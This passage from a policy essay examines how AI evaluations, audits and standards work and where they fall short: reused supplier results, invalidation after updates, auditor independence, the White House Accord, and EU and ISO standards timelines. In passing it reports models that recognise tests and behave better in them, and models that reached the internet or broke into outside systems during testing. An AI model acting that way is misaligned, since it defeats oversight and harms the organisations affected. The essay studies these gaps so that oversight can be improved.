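Evidence labelled as version 4.1 plainly does not cover version 4.2. But if the supplier files it under the product's name alone and does not retest, the logistics company's records may show a valid result for a model that nobody has tested.

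The hardest case is when the supplier retests version 4.2 and misses the ability, because all its customers then inherit the mistake. If 50 customers had each run their own independent tests, each with a 5% chance of noticing the ability, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one noticed it. The real figure would be lower because customers would use many of the same benchmarks, but relying on the supplier's result still leaves one chance to find the ability instead of many.

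The supplier's result may also be correct but irrelevant to the finished product. If the supplier tested the model with only a command line, and the logistics company gave its agent access to customers' networks and a long-term memory, the combined system may be able to do things that neither part could do alone. Under Appia's principle of accountability, the logistics company is responsible for the combined system, although the company may lack the expertise to test it.

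Most of these problems are fairly simple to fix. Each piece of evidence should identify the exact version tested, the tools and safeguards used, an expiry date and the changes that would make it invalid. Suppliers should have to tell customers when they withdraw a result. Customers should also run a short test of the complete product after each update and spend a few hours trying things the supplier did not list. These steps would preserve most of the savings from reusing results and restore some of the independent chances to find what the supplier missed.

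### Changes that make a result invalid

A test result remains an accurate record of what one version did on one day, but over time it becomes a less reliable guide to what the system in use today would do. This affects negative findings more than positive ones, because better prompts can overturn a finding that a capability is absent but not a finding that it is present.

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

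This rule was not written for abilities that appear suddenly. A provider can plan a round of training without foreseeing what the model will learn from it. The Act exempts only changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance, so an unforeseen ability arguably falls outside the exemption. But nobody can apply the rule to that ability until the provider discovers it. A user can also uncover an ability by finding a better prompt, which does not modify the system.

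A rule for general-purpose models would have to cover changes inside and outside the model.

| Change | When the old result stops being enough | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | With every new version | Light tests each time, and a full assessment if a score rises by more than the growth allowance |
| New tools | When the model gets a tool that the testers did not use | Tests of the model with that tool |
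| Wider access | When a new group gets access, or the number of users grows greatly | A search by people with the new group's skills, and a new forecast of rare outputs |
| New elicitation methods | When a method raises a comparable model's score by more than the elicitation allowance | The most important tests, with the new method |

New elicitation methods are the hardest of these to monitor, because they can come from anyone. If a university published a prompting technique that added 9 points to the score of a similar model, the 6-point allowance in the earlier worked example would no longer be large enough, even though the certified model had not changed. The certifier or a public body would have to track such publications, since a developer has little reason to look for evidence against its own certificate.

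However, withdrawing every certificate whenever someone publishes a new technique would make certification nearly worthless. It is more practical to suspend the result and give the developer a short period, perhaps ten working days, to repeat the affected tests. The new results can be compared with recent scores from the tests during training described earlier.

All of this assumes that an assessor can tell which version is in use. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that companies give an outside auditor a checkpoint at least a week before release, but notes that it is hard to verify that the released model is the same. An auditor who has the model file can compute a digital fingerprint, but this would change if the developer altered even one parameter, including when the alteration was harmless. An auditor who can reach the model only through an online interface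 can repeat questions and compare the answers, but these vary even when the model hasn't changed.

### Self-assessment, private auditors and government testers

CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* sets out a neutrality principle, under which drafters should write requirements so that a maker, a customer or an independent body could assess conformity. Laws and contracts therefore have to settle who does the assessment. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) explains who must assess a high-risk system under the AI Act, and when and how. For most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, providers assess their own systems.

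Developers know their own models best and can test them first, but they lose money if a test delays a release. A company can reduce this conflict of interest with an internal audit team that reports directly to the board instead of to the managers responsible for the model. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls who sees the most sensitive information. An internal team might hear about a strange test result that would never reach an outsider, but its members still work for the company. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that assurance at AI developers extended to governance as a whole.

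Private evaluators are more independent, at least in principle, and demand for them is growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. It also raises doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

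The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds serious gaps in them. The employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a lucrative position during an evaluation. The rules require disclosure of competitors' ownership of an evaluator but don't expressly prohibit competitors from controlling one. An evaluator may also fear losing future access if its report is harsh.

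Bak-Coleman's criticism concerns what the rules allow and does not show that any particular evaluation was biased. Stricter wording would easily close the gaps about employment and ownership. The problem of future access is harder to fix, and it is especially serious for unexpected abilities. An evaluator that reports a bad score on an agreed test has only done the job it was hired for, but one that finds a dangerous ability nobody asked about brings the developer unwelcome news and may have exceeded its contract.

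One solution is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Accreditation alone would not remove evaluators' fear of losing access, but a clearinghouse could if it also assigned evaluators to developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most important risks and do more to protect AI companies than people.

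Government testers don't depend on developers for income, and they can use classified knowledge of real threats. In June 2026, a US executive order, EO 14409, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers are asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

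The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers' money because their outside work is restricted. The helmet system already separates these roles.

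Secrecy keeps developers from training models for the tests, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are any good. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complains that almost nobody knows what is in the framework, even after the government released 132 pages of records. A process devoted to cyber capabilities could also miss a sudden gain in biology.

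### Whether access amounts to evidence

A promise of access doesn't guarantee a useful result, whoever the assessor is. Leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure the results are useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

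Anthropic's 141,006 test records illustrate the distinction in Brookings' title. An auditor with unrestricted access to them could read 5,000 at random and still have an 80% chance of missing all six runs from the first three incidents. The auditor also needs a question to answer, a method that could find the answer, enough time and staff, and the freedom to report the results in order to turn access into evidence.

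There are good arguments that access matters. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access (the ability to examine a model's inner workings), because some models recognise tests and may behave better in them. Holz, in the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, points out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified the break-ins.

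Unforeseen abilities are another reason not to require a precise question before granting access, because evaluators who must specify in advance what evidence they want can look only for what they already suspect. METR's findings about the attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from reading OpenAI's records. A good agreement would therefore give evaluators some time for agreed tests, with fixed methods and criteria, and some time to explore freely. Their report should keep the two sets of results separate, because a free search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a well-designed test with the same result.

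### The White House Accord

The United States is about to try private auditing of AI companies on a large scale. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding.

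The Accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for four of the Accord's central goals, as listed in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Companies that miss this deadline face no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. The minimum standards for controls are due by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

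The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before agreeing on the minimum standards. Under ISO/IEC's order, the requirements come before the audit. Auditors can spend January learning how each company works, so the reversal is not a fatal flaw. But if an auditor began the audit without agreed requirements, the company would have more influence over what the auditor examined.

Under the Accord, the companies also hire their own auditors, so the conflicts of interest described above apply to it. An audit of internal controls could still help with unexpected abilities if the auditor checked whether staff search for them, who is told about a surprising result and who has the authority to stop a release. Ordinary auditors know how to answer such questions about an organisation, but they would need AI specialists to judge whether the model itself had a new ability.

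### Microsoft's call for mandatory government testing

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further than the Accord. It proposes a legal requirement for governments to test the most advanced models before release. Companies would still test their own models, and qualified third parties would also assess them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increases. Microsoft's reasons fit the problem of unforeseen abilities well. The company argues that these models may have novel capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that others lack.

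Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because it develops AI models, sells access to other companies' models and is a member of Appia. It wants governments to build on standards and practices already emerging in industry, which could save years of work but also carry over the gaps in those practices. The proposal would leave governments in charge of the requirements and the most important decisions, which reduces this risk if governments have enough experts of their own.

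Such testing would miss a mediocre model with one dangerous skill. It also cannot cover the tools and techniques that users add after release, so governments would need the power to suspend a result and repeat the test. Microsoft's paper recommends that governments be able to impose measures such as monitoring and conditions on deployment.

Microsoft also wants governments to recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. This makes sense for standard benchmarks, since a second laboratory would learn little by running the same items in the same way. It makes less sense for open-ended searches, for the same reason that reusing a supplier's evidence can be risky. If Britain and the United States each searched a model separately, either might find an ability that the other had missed.

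## How standards bodies can keep requirements current

Public and private assessors all need requirements to check against, and those requirements also go out of date. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would release about five in 18 months and ten in 36.

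A requirement keeps getting more out of date after publication. Suppose a committee decides which abilities to test when it starts drafting, and later replaces the whole text at a fixed interval.

| Drafting time | Time between versions | Age of the content at publication | Age at replacement | Releases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 60 months | 17 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 10 |
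| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2 or 3 |

Publishing new versions more often helps only up to a point, because the content ages while it is being drafted. Standards bodies also have to draft faster, at least for the parts that go out of date quickly.

The planned ISO/IEC standard for assessing text-generating systems had only just passed the starting stage when, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

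### The European timetable

The EU has the most at stake in formal AI standards, because its law grants a presumption of conformity to systems that meet them. The dates below come mainly from *AI Act*, a European Parliament research briefing on the law's timetable.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After CEN and CENELEC miss that deadline, the Commission updates the request and allows them until August 2025 |
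| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, having missed the new deadline, adopt emergency measures |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes a package of simpler digital rules |
| 29 May 2026 | The Parliament and the Council adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first of the standards, on quality management |

The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act's final text appeared in July 2024, so the committee started work on requirements that legislators could still change.

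CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures, which the two bodies' technical boards agreed on 14–16 October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments, and the public enquiry would go ahead as usual. If the enquiry's outcome was positive, the two bodies could skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

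Skipping the vote saves time but leaves known problems in the published text. The committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. Software companies similarly release a program and patch it later, and this approach may be sensible for a fast-moving subject. But several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary.

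The European Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" work at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. By 21 October 2026, only one of the ten areas in the request, quality management, had a published standard. The target date for the others is the end of December. After publication, the Commission still has to approve each standard, which it will cite with an annex mapping the standard's clauses to the legal requirements.

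The missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, which have applied since August 2025, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for those duties.

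The first request took 41 months to produce one published standard. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the first would appear in mid-2030, about 11 major releases later. A second attempt might go faster because the committee now exists and the law is settled, but measuring the abilities of general-purpose models is harder than describing a quality management system.

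### Stable requirements with replaceable annexes

Standards bodies can speed up revision by separating the parts of a standard that age slowly from those that age quickly. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose a general standard that sets out processes, families of tests and the structure of the evidence, with separate profiles that set the thresholds for each sector. For example, the general standard might define how to test whether a system copes with unfamiliar data, while a medical profile sets the minimum accuracy for triage and a railway profile sets different limits. They also want standards to require libraries of simulated threats, updated periodically to cover new kinds of attack.

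For general-purpose models, the profiles could cover risks rather than sectors. The main text would require a developer to test for hacking ability, search for unlisted abilities and apply a safety margin. An annex would name the current benchmarks, the number of attempts and the tools that testers must provide. The formal committee would decide the main text by consensus every few years. A smaller panel, perhaps from government institutes, could replace the annex every six months, or within weeks of an incident.

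The drawback is that fewer people would examine the part that determines who passes. A national standards body might spend months debating the main text and then have no say when the panel halves the permitted score. One remedy is to let the panel change tests freely but require the full committee, or a regulator, to approve any change in the level of risk those tests allow.

The Commission reviews a standard before citing it, so a new annex would presumably need a review too. Until then, a developer could gain the presumption of conformity by passing the old tests. The Commission could avoid this by citing only the main text and its rules for choosing tests, with the annex as a separate list. The standard would also need a transition rule, because a full evaluation can take a month or more and the annex might change before it ends. Allowing the old annex for another 60 days would let testers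 finish, although a serious new threat might justify an immediate change.

Even process requirements can go out of date. Before the summer of 2026, a committee might reasonably have told testers to inform a model that it had no internet access. Anthropic's incidents showed that testers also have to verify that the model has no access and explicitly forbid it to use the internet. Adding new benchmarks to an annex would not have corrected the outdated requirement, so the main text needs its own emergency revision procedure.

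### Requirements stated as outcomes

A committee can also avoid revisions by stating the result it wants and leaving the method open. The AI Act does this when it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Providers can then adopt a better method without waiting for the requirement to be revised.

But somebody still has to decide whether the provider achieved the outcome. The provider decides first, an assessor may disagree, and a court may settle the matter years later. Two companies could also prove the same outcome in ways that nobody can compare. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) warn that unclear requirements make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. They cite the EU's data protection law, where legal uncertainty hurt small and medium-sized companies most.

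They contrast AI with diagnostic tests for HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19. The Commission's specification for these tests sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to record and what threshold the results must meet. CEN and CENELEC call such requirements "objectively verifiable". A committee can write them because it knows which virus the test must find, but it has no equivalent target for an unforeseen AI ability.

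A standard can set a verifiable outcome for testing. It might require an evaluation with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a model's success rate from 2% to 6%, or a search team that finds at least eight of ten planted abilities. An assessor can check either result without knowing which benchmark the team will use next year. Bisconti and Galisai suggest something similar for reproducibility. They would require the measured property to stay stable under controlled variation, such as changes in the prompt or the hardware, but would not require a second laboratory to obtain identical outputs, because AI models give varying answers.

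Defining standards by outcomes also matters when a government regulator revises them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes that a US regulator set standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and never lower them below a level already set. This rule would stop companies from lobbying for weaker protection if the standard were an outcome, such as the greatest acceptable chance of a successful attack. But if the standard specified particular tests, the regulator might keep a saturated benchmark because removing it could look like lowering the level. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a general review, but tests need updating far more often.

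### A code of practice as a bridge

The EU already has an interim arrangement, the Code of Practice, which appeared about a year after the Act. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but it is not a formal standard, so it did not need a vote by national standards bodies.

The Code's main drawback is legal uncertainty, because its signatories get no presumption of conformity. It can accommodate new methods quickly because it leaves so much to signatories, but that also makes their results hard to compare.

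As an interim measure, the Code is useful partly for what standards bodies can learn from its use. The AI Office receives model reports from signatories, so it could compare the margins they chose with what later happened. If developers that tested at every doubling of compute found new abilities before release, and those that tested less often found them afterwards, a standards committee would have good evidence for setting a maximum interval between tests. Copying the Code into a standard without such a comparison would give its vague provisions more authority without making them clearer.

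The Commission has not yet asked any committee to turn the Code into a standard. It could do so soon and limit the request to subjects on which signatories already have experience, such as the content of a test report. If it waited until every part was ready, developers and authorities would have no presumption of conformity to rely on in the meantime, possibly into the 2030s.

### Specialist bodies that feed the formal ones

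Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between institutions. Formal standards bodies would handle well-established, "trailing-edge" problems through general process and management standards. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models. The formal bodies would partner with these groups instead of competing with them.

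The interviews support this division. Formal bodies have a strong reputation, broad representation and established certification schemes, but their consensus procedures are slow. Efforts to include more people have sometimes slowed these procedures further, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled. One participant estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, so a model might be obsolete before an expert who joined to help with it could contribute fully.

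ISO and IEC have faster procedures, such as letting an outside organisation write its own specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny increases the risk of corporate capture.

Another option is to replace the formal bodies altogether. This happened with the internet, where ISO had little success and newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force set the standards. But companies had a strong reason to agree on common internet standards, because they needed them to connect their networks. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so companies have less reason to agree on a strict one without outside pressure. Formal bodies can supply some of that pressure because governments already rely on them.

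Government institutes may be better placed than consortia to do the specialist work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites their technical expertise, their international focus, and their ability to bring people together while belonging to government. Their speed is less certain. According to UK AISI, the International Network dates from 2024 and completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, which is about as long as a quick ISO standard takes. But it finished the guidance within about six months of the American draft it built on.

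The drawback is narrower representation. The ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI has 45 participating countries, while the Network has ten members, and a consortium may represent mainly the companies that fund it. Companies can also choose whichever specification is most convenient. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes seemed weakly connected to the formal bodies, so good specifications might never reach the committees that could give them wider authority.

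Their conclusions come from a case study of fairness in language models, which they do not present as representative of every issue. Fairness depends heavily on local law and values. People can more easily agree on whether a model can break into a network, so formal bodies might achieve more there than the interviews suggest. How much of that ability is acceptable is also a question of values, which technical experts have no special authority to answer.

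Software can also become a standard without a committee. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation tool, and suggest that it could become the industry standard. An update to such a tool could reach testers within days, but so would any mistake in it. The tool's maintainers would also make choices that a committee would normally debate.

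### Best practice first, a standard later

Britain has chosen a gradual approach. On 22 September 2026, the prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains how the institute will work with developers and others on practices "that could later inform formal technical standards". The institute argues that progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, especially since risks now arise while developers are still building a model. It does not seek to make its practices mandatory.

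This order of work lets people try a method before a committee writes it into a standard. A US official who presented draft guidance on AI misuse said its contents would probably have looked different six months earlier, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Guidance is easier to update than a standard because nobody's certificate depends on it.

Standards bodies can also draw on companies' safety frameworks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that standards for managing AI risk have well-developed terms and practices but were written for systems that predate general-purpose AI. It also finds that companies update their frameworks more regularly than the standards are updated. A standards body could combine the standards' clear terms with the methods that developers have tried on recent models.

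Companies can ignore voluntary best practice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps that guidance alone cannot close, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and to stop dangerous development.

"Later" is also open-ended, so the institute could state in advance when a practice is ready for a standards body. For example, it could submit a testing method once three independent evaluators had used it on two generations of models and obtained consistent results. At the recent pace, two generations would take roughly seven months. If the results were inconsistent, the institute would revise or drop the method before it became hard to change.

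### OpenAI's proposal for common measurements

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, along with common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. The company wants the United States to lead. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that AI institutes around the world would help set standards through the US centre. They would use shared measures to classify incidents, both in tests before release and in the real world. The proposal came just after US and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

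Jurisdictions classify AI incidents differently, and common measures would help fix this. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, fits a category in the EU's Code but not in California's law. Without a shared scale, a government that receives a notice from abroad might not know whether the event was minor or an emergency. A scale could start with observable facts, such as whether a model left its test environment, how many outside systems it entered and how long it ran before someone stopped it. Institutes could agree on these without first settling how to measure intelligence or predict new abilities.

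Agreement on capability will take longer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, offers its plan only as a starting point for shared safety standards. The company's exchange with Anthropic over perplexity has not yet produced a common measure.

Giving one country's centre a leading role is probably faster than seeking agreement among 45 countries, but it exposes the work to that country's politics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an example from the same week: on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Britain regained access after 17 days. An institute that cannot test the newest models can contribute little to a common measurement, so an international arrangement would need guaranteed access that no single government could suspend.

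A measurement also has to affect a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed governance framework, apparently OpenAI's blueprint for the United States, under which the US centre would have to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether the centre had enough staff to finish on time. An unexpected ability makes this worse, because it tends to lengthen the evaluation when more time matters most.

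### Whether to standardise an immature science

All these designs assume that there is something worth standardising, and the first argument for waiting is that this content is still missing. Pouget and Zuhdi cite a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre of eight promising AI standards, which rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and level of detail. Engineers can break ordinary software into components and check each one, but they have to judge most machine-learning systems by extensive testing, which may not predict how a system will behave in a new situation. An older software safety standard recommends against using AI where safety is critical.

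Evaluators and companies have made similar admissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the metrology of AI safety "still relatively immature". Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, said many practices in the draft US guidance on misuse were impossible to act on because technical guidance was lacking. They wanted the US institute to label recommendations that depend on future research as "aspirational".

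A poor test can also become hard to remove. Developers build it into their training process, evaluators invest in the equipment, and regulators want new scores they can compare with old ones. If a committee in 2021 had required exact-match scoring for every hazardous task, developers would have recorded scores of zero for years, which would have seemed reassuring even as their models steadily improved. Replacing the rule would have meant admitting that earlier certificates were based on weak evidence.

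A strong argument against waiting is that developers are releasing the models anyway. In November 2026, the British committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without a standard, each provider has to invent its own proof of safety and each assessor has to judge evidence in an unfamiliar form. If standards bodies wait, people will still rely on immature tests, but individual companies will choose them. Waiting may also slow the science, because researchers learn which methods work by comparing many results obtained in the same way.

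Pouget and Zuhdi's evidence supports caution, but they do not recommend waiting. They want standards bodies to state precisely which technologies and uses each standard covers. They also want the Commission to consider writing guidelines on questions that technical committees lack the authority to judge, such as risks to fundamental rights.

The effect of a weak standard depends largely on whether it replaces better work or adds to it. Suppose six of ten developers have their own tests, which catch a dangerous ability 70% of the time, and the other four don't test. On average, developers catch the ability 42% of the time. A committee then requires a common test that catches it 40% of the time.

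| Response to the new standard | Average chance of catching the ability |
|---|---|
| No standard | 42% |
| All ten run only the common test | 40% |
| All ten run the common test, and six also keep their own | 65% |

The last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the two tests miss abilities independently. But even a poor standard can help a great deal if careful developers keep running their own tests. A presumption of conformity gives them a reason to stop running those tests, because they receive it for passing the common test and gain nothing extra for finding more abilities. A standard for an immature science should therefore state that its tests are a minimum, and should withhold the presumption from a developer that drops a more sensitive test without good reason.

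A committee can standardise the more settled subjects first. Evaluators already know how to record a model's version, count attempts, calculate a confidence interval and check that a test environment has no internet connection. Requirements on these subjects would probably remain valid for several generations of models. It is much less settled which benchmark to use, how much to allow for weak elicitation and where to set a risk tier. On these subjects, ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification, a precursor to a full standard that is used where significant uncertainty remains. They have chosen this form for ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the use of AI in safety-related functions.

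### The influence of companies

A company can also use the word "standard" to make its own tests seem more authoritative than they are. It might publish a test that suits its models, persuade a consortium to adopt it, and then tell regulators that it meets the industry standard. The company could be honest at each step, yet no outsider would have asked whether the test could detect the dangers that matter.

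Several standards writers interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi saw grounds for this concern, saying that certain large technology companies had significant influence. One described paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while experts from civil society struggle to find five. Each country has only one vote in ISO and IEC, but a multinational company can affect several votes by placing employees in several national committees.

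Outsiders have trouble checking how much this matters because ongoing European projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed an inquiry into the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

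Developers of the most advanced models have been less involved in the formal bodies than in newer groups. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and some others were largely absent. OpenAI now says it participates in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, the Frontier Model Forum, the Appia Foundation and several other bodies. In a separate policy statement, it promises to advance industry-led standards "with or without government support".

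There are good replies to the charge of self-interest. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so a committee without them might write untestable requirements. A voluntary effort can also begin before a legislature acts. In its statement, OpenAI also supports international rules on when development should slow or stop, which could seriously harm its business. A company's interest in a test does not make the test bad. Perplexity has the same flaws whoever proposes it, and researchers found them quickly because OpenAI published its figures.

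These replies justify letting companies propose tests, but not letting them decide what counts as passing. A standards body could separate the two tasks. Developers and evaluators would write and try the methods, while a regulator or a committee without an industry majority would set the acceptable level of risk. The standards body would publish who proposed each test, any objections the committee rejected, and the results for models already known to have the ability being tested. If those models scored low, the committee would have a clear reason to reject the test. Public funding would also help by giving independent experts time to raise objections.
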